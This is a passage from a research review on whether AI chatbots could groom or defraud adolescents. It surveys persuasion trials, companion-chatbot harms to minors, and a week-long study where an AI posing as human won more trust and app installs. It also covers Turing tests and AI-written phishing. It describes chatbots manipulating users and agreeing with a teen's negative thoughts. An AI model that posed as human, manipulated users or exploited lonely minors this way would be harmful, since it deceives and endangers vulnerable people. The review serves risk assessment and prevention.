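Adults are not obviously better at detecting a false identity. In *I'm 13. I'm online. U believe me?*, Drouin, Egan and colleagues (2018) had students aged 19 to 38, with no special training, pose as a 13-year-old boy or girl in private chats with 262 adults. When the students stated the false age and gender, between 83% and 88% of the adults believed the age and at least 94% believed the gender. These adults were told an age, whereas the pupils had to guess one, so the two sets of figures cannot show which group is worse. They do show that a false identity in a text chat fools most people of any age, even without AI. A model's advantage would be that it could keep up the disguise for longer or with more people at once.

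### How adolescents respond to a friendly chatbot

Studies have not yet settled whether a chatbot's warmth can win over a young person. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested a small part of that question in a preregistered experiment with 284 American parent-child pairs, with the children aged 11 to 15. Every participant read two short conversations in which a student complained to an AI chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project.

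One chatbot, with a "relational" style, wrote in the first person, expressed sympathy and promised to always be there. The other, with a "transparent" style, was also supportive but said that AI has no feelings and talked about what students in general experience. The conversations were nearly equal in length and contained similar advice. Participants read them in random order and then chose the chatbot they would prefer for themselves or, if they were parents, for their child.

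Among children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% the transparent one and 19% both. Parents also favoured the relational chatbot, but less strongly, with 53% choosing it and 29% the transparent one. The children's percentages exclude 27 who wanted to talk to neither chatbot and four who were unsure. If they are included, about 60% of the children chose the relational chatbot.

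Children rated the relational chatbot as more human-like and likeable than the transparent one. The clearest difference was in emotional closeness, which they rated 3.6 out of 5 for the relational chatbot and 2.8 for the transparent one. The difference in trust was smaller, at 3.9 or 4.0 against 3.6, and Kim and colleagues do not list it among the effects that held up in their additional checks. Children found the two chatbots about equally helpful.

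Children who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. They also had poorer peer relationships than children who liked both styles. Kim and colleagues conclude that vulnerable adolescents may be especially drawn to the relational style.

However, "vulnerable" is a relative term here. The questionnaires use a scale on which the average young person scores 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Children who preferred the relational chatbot scored 51 for anxiety, while those who preferred the transparent one scored 45. Stress was somewhat above average in the first group, at 56. The groups did not differ significantly in depressive symptoms. The preference is therefore common among ordinary children, and it would be a mistake to look for the risk only among those who are visibly struggling.

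The experiment is limited as evidence about fraud. Children read a conversation of fewer than 200 words and did not take part in it. Nobody asked them to do anything, and both chatbots gave sensible advice. The transparent version contained reminders that it was an AI and also had a cooler tone, so the results cannot show whether a warm chatbot that was open about being an AI would have felt just as close.

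Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did not observe the strong emotional trust in chatbots that news reports have described. For *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, they surveyed 153 middle-school students in China and interviewed some teenagers in more depth. The students reported fairly high trust in chatbots but used them mostly as tools for finding information and improving their school writing. They tended to overestimate how much they knew about AI.

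Students with greater psychological resilience, meaning the ability to recover from difficulties, trusted chatbots more. This need not contradict the American finding, because trusting a study aid is different from wanting a sympathetic listener. A confident student may rely on a chatbot because it usually gives good answers, while a lonely one may return to it because it seems to care. An offender would want to exploit the lonely student's response. Neither study followed children over time, so it is also unclear whether loneliness draws them to chatbots or heavy use makes them lonelier.

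### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are conversational agents that companies sell as friends, partners or fictional characters. Large numbers of minors have held long, personal conversations with them by choice, a situation no laboratory could arrange.

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend on the definition. Kim and colleagues cite a survey published in 2025 by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, in which roughly three-quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion and a third had used one for social relationships. But the definition included general assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them to talk about their day or their feelings, so "three-quarters" should not be read as the share of teenagers with an artificial friend. Later that year, the Pew Research Center asked different questions and found that 64% of American teenagers used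 chatbots of any kind and 9% used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services. Even 9% would be nearly two million young people in the United States.

In 2025, the American child-safety groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested what Character.AI's companion chatbots write to minors by having adult researchers open accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation, the researchers logged 669 exchanges that they judged harmful, including sexual exploitation and emotional manipulation. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats later that year.

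An audit of this kind shows that software on the open market that wasn't built for crime could produce manipulative conversation for an account that gave a child's age. It can't show how a real child would have responded, because an adult wrote the child's side and could steer the exchange. The number of exchanges counted as harmful also depends on the judgement of groups that campaign for stricter rules.

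Lawsuits involve real children, but only in the most tragic cases. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversation with one of its characters, and she blamed the product's design. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. In January 2026, the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others brought by families in different states. No jury in the Garcia case will therefore decide whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

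General assistants have led to similar claims. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Kim and colleagues, the chat records in widely reported cases of this kind contain intimate and highly affirming language, and sometimes agreement with the young person's negative thoughts. A complaint gives one side's case, and suicide rarely has a single cause, but the records are good evidence that some adolescents confided in software over long periods and treated it as someone close to them.

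These adolescents knew, or had been told, that they were talking to an AI. If some became attached anyway, a model evidently writes well enough to sustain a bond with a minor. In sextortion or romance fraud, a bond might form more easily if the AI posed as a person, because the adolescent would not know it was an AI.

However, adolescents' attachment to companion chatbots does not establish that they would do what a criminal's chatbot asked. Companion users start the conversation, usually on a service they chose, and get the company they wanted. A criminal's chatbot would have to approach someone who had not sought it out, deal with signs of doubt, such as a request for a video call, and persuade the person to do something that could hurt them. Companion products provide almost no evidence about that kind of persuasion. Some adolescents may confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and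 will not gossip at school, and they might be more guarded with a stranger they believed was human.

### Whether adolescents are more gullible than adults

Adults lose far more money to romance fraud than adolescents do, which might not be expected if adolescents were simply easier to deceive. Bouma-Sims and colleagues note research suggesting that middle-aged people are especially susceptible to romance scams, and that people aged 60 or older are the most likely to report falling victim to internet fraud in general.

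The amount people lose is a poor measure of gullibility because it depends on how much they have, and romance-baiting groups soon drop targets without savings. Reported losses are also skewed, since people who lose more are more likely to report it, and a teenager may rather lose a small sum than tell a parent.

Research on adults doesn't show a steady change in susceptibility to phishing with age either. The review *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists some experiments in which older adults were more susceptible than younger ones, some in which they were less susceptible, and some with no difference. Different lures work on different people. A 14-year-old is a likely target for an offer of free game currency but not for a false investment.

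There is therefore little evidence that adolescents are worse than adults at spotting lies. In the one direct comparison, on giveaway scams, they did about as well as adults, and adults are easily deceived by a false age in a chat. The youngest adolescents may be a partial exception, because their reasoning is still developing and, in the English schools, pupils aged 11 and 12 were worse at judging strangers than those aged 15 and 16.

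There is better evidence that adolescents find it harder to resist pressure, particularly when they are afraid or when it comes from someone they take for a peer. They also have more to fear from some threats. For a teenager, exposure to a few hundred schoolmates can seem like exposure to the whole world, and going to the police may mean telling their parents first. An adult with the same ability to detect lies might have a lawyer, a partner to confide in, or enough experience to expect the embarrassment to pass. An offender can exploit these differences even after the victim realises the friendship was false.

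## Experiments on how well AI persuades adults

Researchers have run dozens of trials of how well language models persuade people, nearly all with adults and most about politics. The trials measure how much a conversation with a model changes people's opinions and, in a few cases, whether people then sign a petition or give money. None simulates a crime, but they can show how much influence a model has over someone who is already talking to it, which is one factor in how useful it would be to an offender.

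### How a persuasion trial works

Participants first state an opinion, for instance how strongly they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to one of two conversations with a chatbot. In one, the chatbot is told to argue for a particular side. In the other, the control conversation, it chats about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so any clear difference between their final ratings is the effect of the persuasion. The control group is needed because people's answers change a little between the two ratings even when nobody argues with them.

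The chatbot usually writes most of the conversation. In one trial in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the typical participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614.

Many trials report their effects in percentage points, meaning the average change on the 0–100 scale. An effect of 10 points could come from one person moving 40 points and three others not moving at all, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds.

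Other trials report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results across different scales. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moves the average by about half a point. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuaded group ranks above 64% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, that person would rank above 51%.

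### Models against human persuaders

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed, compared with the 50% expected if they were evenly matched. Without the facts, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

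The human debaters had no particular reason to try hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid their human persuaders for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz, while a human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes towards the wrong one. They chose the answer they were steered towards 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with humans. When that answer was wrong, the rates were 45.7% and 35.4%.

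People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so people would have given many of those wrong answers without a persuader. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. It was about 15 percentage points with a deceptive Claude and 8 with a deceptive human.

This quiz resembles fraud in that the persuader misled people and they lost money by believing it. But Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each further question. Participants who had seen through one of Claude's false arguments became less willing to follow it, while seeing through a human made no such difference. A quiz taker who knows an answer can catch the deception at once, whereas someone who believes a distant friend is real may have nothing to check until the friend asks for money.

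In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with much stronger human opponents, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved political opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary participants.

The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had also been coached by then. An AI agent posing as a teenager would need the same limits, because no teenager answers a chat message with 300 words in a second. The tie is still a strong result, because most offenders are not champion debaters, and the coached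 debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, about twice the 4.7 points that ordinary participants managed.

Some comparisons have found less of an advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested 5,267 people and found a chatbot no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools earlier comparisons with humans, attributes much of the wide variation in results to context. The 2026 trials used newer models, which may explain some of the difference.

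### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A tenfold increase in model scale added about 1.6 points to the effect. Differences in later training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points.

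Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker seeing how it is used. An offender who wanted a persuasive model might therefore not need one of the largest commercial systems, where the provider could notice the misuse.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2026 contest with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

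This mechanism may not carry over to grooming or romance fraud, because a false friend relies more on attention and an invented life story than on policy facts. But false claims are probably hard to notice there too.

### Personal data and repeated contact

An offender who has studied a teenager's profile could have a model tailor its messages to that person. The debate study shows that GPT-4 with personal facts outperformed human debaters, but not that the facts were the reason. GPT-4 originally appeared to be more persuasive with the facts than without them, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, *Author Correction*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, reported a calculation error and revised the P value to 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

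In the much larger British trials, tailoring arguments with personal data added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Tailoring therefore helps political arguments a little at most.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 adults talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had a memory of earlier conversations, some had the participant's answers to a long survey, and some had no information about the participant. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about the same amount in all three groups. After the first day, those with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, perhaps because its familiarity seemed intrusive. The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster when the chatbot had a memory.

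Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison group for the growth in closeness. Still, the results suggest that daily contact builds trust more than having personal information about the victim does. They do not cover the use of personal data in sextortion threats, which are more frightening when the offender knows who the victim's friends are.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

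In all these trials, the researchers set up the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that had to arise during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end of eight weeks some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

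Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on the issue, the overt conversation would have moved 21% of voters. The covert persuasion would have moved about 1%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The main reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. Even among users whom the covert arguments did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068, and the views of users who had more than twice as many such conversations as others shifted no further. The covert arguments were also a weak form of persuasion because they were passing remarks in chats about other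 topics, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the overt group.

Timing also exaggerates the gap between the overt and covert effects. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, but some of the covert remarks were weeks old when they measured their effect. In the British trials of 2025, about 40% of the initial effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at that rate, it would fall to roughly 0.14 after a month, about four times the covert effect instead of ten.

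### When the offender chooses the topic

Once a person replies, a fraudster chooses what to talk about, keeps returning to it and decides when to make a request. Covert persuasion was very weak in the field experiment because the right subject rarely came up, and a fraudster largely avoids that problem. The overt conversation is therefore the better guide to the influence an agent could have.

The overt conversation also differs from fraud because its purpose was obvious. Participants rated that chatbot as far more intent on persuading them than a control chatbot, and many moved towards its position anyway. A smaller experiment on the same platform comes closer to fraud, in which the offender controls the topic and hides the purpose. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably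 to some of them. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Hiding the purpose probably helps the persuader, because people tend to resist more when they recognise that someone wants to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a general warning about AI persuasion in two studies with 3,208 people and found that it gave some protection. A victim of grooming or romance fraud gets no such warning from the offender.

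The trials paid people to take part, but an offender has to get a stranger to reply and keep talking. The measured effects therefore apply only to people who stay in the conversation, who may be a small fraction of those an offender contacts.

Opinions on basic income are also far from the personal boundaries that grooming wears down. Moral judgments are closer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change what people consider wrong. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated scenarios such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone judged a scenario harshly and for severity when they judged it mildly. On a nine-point scale, harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both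 changes were still present two weeks later.

These results are less certain than those of the large trials. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The control scenarios were a poor check for this drift because their ratings started near the middle on average, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but their only evidence is that participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which is weaker evidence than asking them directly.

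Models also use persuasive language without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations in which people asked five models for information or advice. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63% of popular human answers to the same questions on Reddit. The definition was broad, including logical arguments and encouragement, and the conversations involved no real users, so the study measured the models' style rather than their influence.

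Models relied mostly on logic, and in conversations about mental health, more than half of their replies offered encouragement. They rarely or never used time pressure and threats, which appeared in some of the human answers. So a model's default style is much better suited to building trust than to extracting money or images.

Instructions can change how a model tries to persuade people without making it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 10,101 people, run for Google DeepMind. In discussions of public policy, telling the model to use manipulative techniques raised the share of its replies that contained them from 9% to 30%. The instructed model did not change opinions significantly more than a version given the same goal without that instruction. Google DeepMind also used the method to assess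 its model Gemini 3 Pro.

### From changing an opinion to getting someone to act

An offender needs the victim to act, and how well a chatbot changes people's opinions is a poor guide to how well it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

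Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same holds in fraud, a request would work best on someone who already wants to say yes, and building trust creates that willingness. An agent that could keep up a convincing friendship might then need little skill in argument.

A few trials involved money. In the 2026 contest with human experts, professional fundraisers and an AI each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new chance to donate and detected neither effect.

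The Google DeepMind trials included a task more like investment fraud. A chatbot promoted one of two invented funds, and participants could then stake a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy. More of them staked the bonus after talking to the chatbot than after reading information cards. In a similar task about food supplements, the chatbot changed some people's preferences but had no significant effect on whether they gave up money for a trial.

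How much people trust a chatbot also doesn't always match how readily they comply with its requests. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 360 people one of eight chatbots with different personalities, which asked for a charitable donation. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less but tended to donate more when using them, although personality as a whole had no significant effect on donations. Across all the chatbots, people who reported more trust donated more. Trust ratings are therefore an incomplete substitute for observing how people respond to a chatbot's requests.

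These actions are still far from harmful. Signing takes almost no effort, the donations went to a real charity, and participants invested at most about a pound, which they had just received. The request to install an app in Gressel and colleagues' week-long trial tested trust more directly, but those participants didn't have much to lose either. In the Google DeepMind trials, the model sometimes appealed to fear when it argued about public policy, but that is very different from a personal threat. The trials are relevant to the friendly part of grooming and to persuading someone to lend or invest, but they provide very little evidence about a teenager who pays because of a threat.

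### From adults to adolescents

These trials tested adults, and results do not transfer reliably even between groups of adults. In the Google DeepMind trials, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results from British adults are therefore a weak basis for predicting how a 13-year-old in any country would respond.

The best guess is that older adolescents would respond to calm argument much as adults do, because their reasoning is about as mature. Younger adolescents may be easier to persuade. When AI was compared with human experts, its advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and an 11-year-old knows less than an adult about most subjects, including romance and money.

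The larger uncertainty is that no chatbot in the trials posed as someone of the participant's own age, offered romance or made a threat. Research on adolescent development suggests that young people differ most from adults in how they respond to peers and fear, so the adult results could understate the risk to adolescents. They could also overstate it, because much of the measured effect came from long, factual messages that would look odd in a chat between teenagers. A trial in which a chatbot openly debated school uniforms with 16-year-olds would raise few ethical problems, but it would test only calm persuasion.

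## Experiments in which an AI deceives people or wins their trust

To be useful for grooming or romance fraud, a conversational agent would have to pass for a person and win the victim's trust before the offender asked for anything. Persuasion trials seldom test either ability. Other experiments have examined how close people feel to an AI presented as human, how well they can tell AI from humans, and how often they click on links in AI-written emails. Of these, only the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues combines a false identity, a relationship that develops over time, and a final request.

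### A week of messages with a human and an AI

The participants had volunteered for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each of them texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. They also filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner.

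The 22 people who finished the trial trusted the AI more than the human partner, giving it an average score of 3.78 out of 5, against 3.31 (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, WIRED). If people really trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 7 of every 1,000 such trials (p = 0.007). The participants were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, aged from 18 to over 65, and most had a university degree.

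The overall score is an average of several scales. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and on the feeling of connection during conversation. On reliableness, and on a scale designed for trust in online contacts, the lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.076 and 0.085). Participants therefore seem to have warmed to the AI more than they came to rely on it. One called it "a very good listener", and participants typically sent it more than twice as many messages as they sent the human.

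About ten of the 22 participants (46%) complied with the AI's request about the app, compared with about four (18%) who complied with the human's.

Chance can have a large effect on numbers this small. Each participant received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many of the four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If all four did, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If one of the four turned the AI down, the figure rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value for it, although they give one for trust.

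### Other explanations for the gap

The human partner suggested a puzzle game, while the AI suggested a productivity app that it claimed to have written. Trying an app a friend has made is a different favour from playing a game, and some people don't like games. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could have avoided the problem by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

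The human partners may also have been easy to beat. Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human as an expert in romance scams. But according to the paper, the human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked real offenders' months of practice and the desperation of people forced to do this work, and that real offenders would probably have done better. The trial therefore can't show whether an AI would outperform a practised criminal.

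Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out for lack of time or interest. Those who found the chats tedious were probably more likely to leave, so the people who stayed may have been unusually receptive. Counting the ten dropouts as refusals lowers the compliance rates to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

The participants who stayed had agreed to keep talking every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. They also knew they were in a university study, which may have made a stranger's app seem safe. Both conditions would raise compliance with either partner, so they cast more doubt on the 46% figure than on the AI's lead.

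Gressel and colleagues argue that other people may be in more danger than the study's participants, because a university sample is likely to know more about technology than typical targets do. This is plausible for noticing technical clues but less so for deciding whom to trust. Educated people can still be lonely, and people who volunteer for a study of online friendship may be more open to strangers than most.

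Nobody in the trial risked money, and nobody was under 18. The researchers ran it in early 2025 with models that are now old. Newer models may be better at conversation, but their developers may have made them harder to misuse, so it is unclear how a repeat would turn out.

Others who cite the trial tend to leave out these limits. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud with generative AI, repeats the two compliance rates and calls them "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators. The trial's own conclusion is only that models "may match humans in building emotional trust".

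### Recognising the AI afterwards

According to Greenberg, only one participant realized without being told that one of the partners was an AI. Several others had moments of doubt, but nearly all of them decided that the partner was human. When the researchers revealed at the end that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing.

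Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias. Once people knew an AI was involved, they probably reinterpreted oddities they had earlier overlooked or explained away. Similarly, fraud victims often say they recognised the warning signs only after learning they had been deceived.

The answer may have seemed obvious because of hindsight, but the conversations must also have contained real clues. If participants had only been rewriting their memories, they would have picked the human about as often as the AI. The task had also become much easier, because participants now knew that exactly one of two familiar partners was an AI and could compare them. They had no particular reason to do so during the week.

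This is mildly encouraging for prevention because it suggests that people can use such clues once something prompts them to look. But a teenager with one new online friend has nobody to compare that friend with, and may not want to look. Checking for AI would also falsely reassure the teenager if the offender was a real person, as in the case of the student in Lagos.

### Closeness in a larger experiment

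No published study appears to have repeated the week-long trial with more people. The nearest larger experiment lasted about 15 minutes per person and measured closeness rather than compliance. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied 492 university students in Germany, aged 18 to 35. Each student answered questions and, after each answer, read a reply to the same question from a partner of the same gender. The students believed the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected all the replies in advance, some from human volunteers and some from PaLM 2, an older Google model.

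Some students discussed everyday topics and others discussed personal, emotional ones. They then rated their closeness to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. When students thought their partner was human and the topics were personal, those talking to the AI reported more closeness than those talking to a person (4.48 against 3.85, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations). On everyday topics, human partners scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), but that difference could be due to chance. Averaged over both kinds of topic, AI and human partners scored about the same.

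The AI's replies to the personal questions contained more words about the self, feelings and relationships than the human volunteers' replies did. Students felt closer to partners who wrote this way, and they disclosed slightly more about themselves to the AI. Kleinert and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage probably came from its apparent openness. An AI has no past to be embarrassed about, so it can make up personal details freely, while the volunteers were revealing real facts about themselves to a stranger.

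People may also bond with an AI that seems similar to them. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, found that anxious people felt more connected to a model that wrote as though it were anxious too, even though they knew it was an AI.

Other students in the German study were told at the start that their partner was an AI, which was true for half of them. They felt less close to the partner than students who believed they were talking to a human (3.72 against 4.17), but they still felt closer at the end than at the beginning. AI disclosure, in which a system tells people it is an AI, might therefore weaken a bond without preventing it. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". This overstates the result, because the researchers found no significant evidence that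 the label changed the size of the AI's advantage.

This experiment is much larger than the week-long trial, and its researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance. They had expected humans to create more closeness than the AI, so they are less likely to have designed the study to favour the AI. But only six people supplied the human side of the personal conversations, and they could not respond to anything a student wrote. The researchers also excluded people with mental health problems, who may include some of those most at risk from a false friend.

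Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but almost half of the students handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation for a useful comparison. The study therefore can't show whether the extra closeness made students more willing to take a risk for the partner.

### Telling AI from people in text

The students in Germany had no reason to suspect an AI. A Turing test is harder for a machine because the judge is trying to detect it. In the standard version, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell the two apart.

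Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first such passes. The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), covers 1,023 five-minute games with 284 students and paid online participants. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played a character that the researchers had given it, judges took it, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73% of games, compared with 36% when it had no character. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, which shows that they could usually spot a weak imitation.

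Longer conversations helped the judges only a little, if at all. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, an article by Dolan (2026) for the news site PsyPost, describes a further test with 205 people and 15-minute conversations. Judges took the newer GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. The lower figure might reflect the longer conversation or the different model. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 is a better comparison because both tests included it. Its success rate was 65% among online participants in the short games and 56% in the long ones.

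Judges mostly relied on small talk, which they used in 61% of the short games. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to spot the AI, probably because models are trained on a lot of writing about them. A teenager would naturally ask a new friend the same questions. Age and experience with chatbots made no consistent difference to the judges' accuracy. All of the judges were adults, but growing up with the technology may not help teenagers spot an AI either.

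The students were somewhat better judges than the online participants. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a statement from UC San Diego, where the research took place, suggests that the students could test each other on shared experiences and details of campus life. A teenager could do the same with someone who claims to attend a nearby school, but not with a supposed teenager from another country.

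In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges tried to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a person in 36 games. They were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The sample is small, but it suggests that clumsy wording is no longer a dependable warning sign, even in a less widely spoken language such as Finnish.

People have done better in other tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), participants joined group discussions with several people and AI systems, and their judgements of which were human were right 72% of the time. The AI messages were much longer than the human ones, which may have given them away. This fits the wide gap between GPT-4.5's results with and without a character. A model does not automatically sound like a person, so an offender who makes no effort to disguise it may have little success.

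Voices were also easier to judge than text at the start of 2026. Listeners in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right about 73% of the time about whether a voice was a person or an AI, and none of the speech systems passed as human. A voice call may therefore reveal an AI that text would hide, but listeners were still wrong more than a quarter of the time, and speech systems are likely to improve.

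These tests probably overstate how well people can spot an AI outside the laboratory. The judges knew that an AI might be present and had nothing to lose by wrongly accusing a person. A teenager who asks whether a new friend is real risks offending someone they like.

### Phishing trials

Phishing trials are most relevant to the contact stage. Researchers in these trials measure behaviour by counting clicks instead of asking people how they feel, and some of the trials are far larger than the studies of friendship.

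One of the earliest studies, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), found that 30% to 44% of people clicked on a link in an email written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote by an expert method. A year later, the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). The control group received an ordinary phishing email, and 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

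With about 25 people in each group, identical percentages don't prove that AI and experts are equally good. The true rates could differ by more than 20 percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, as Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) made clear when they first released the results in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. Participants had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, and they expected targeted marketing emails. Both would make a click more likely than in real life.

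In a much larger trial, people clicked more often on personalised emails written by a human expert than on those written by an AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 addresses at a university as part of its security training. Of the people who received a personalised email, 24.2% (24 of 99) clicked when the human expert wrote it, compared with 10.0% when an AI did. For generic emails, the rate was 4.1% when a person wrote them and 3.7% when an AI did.

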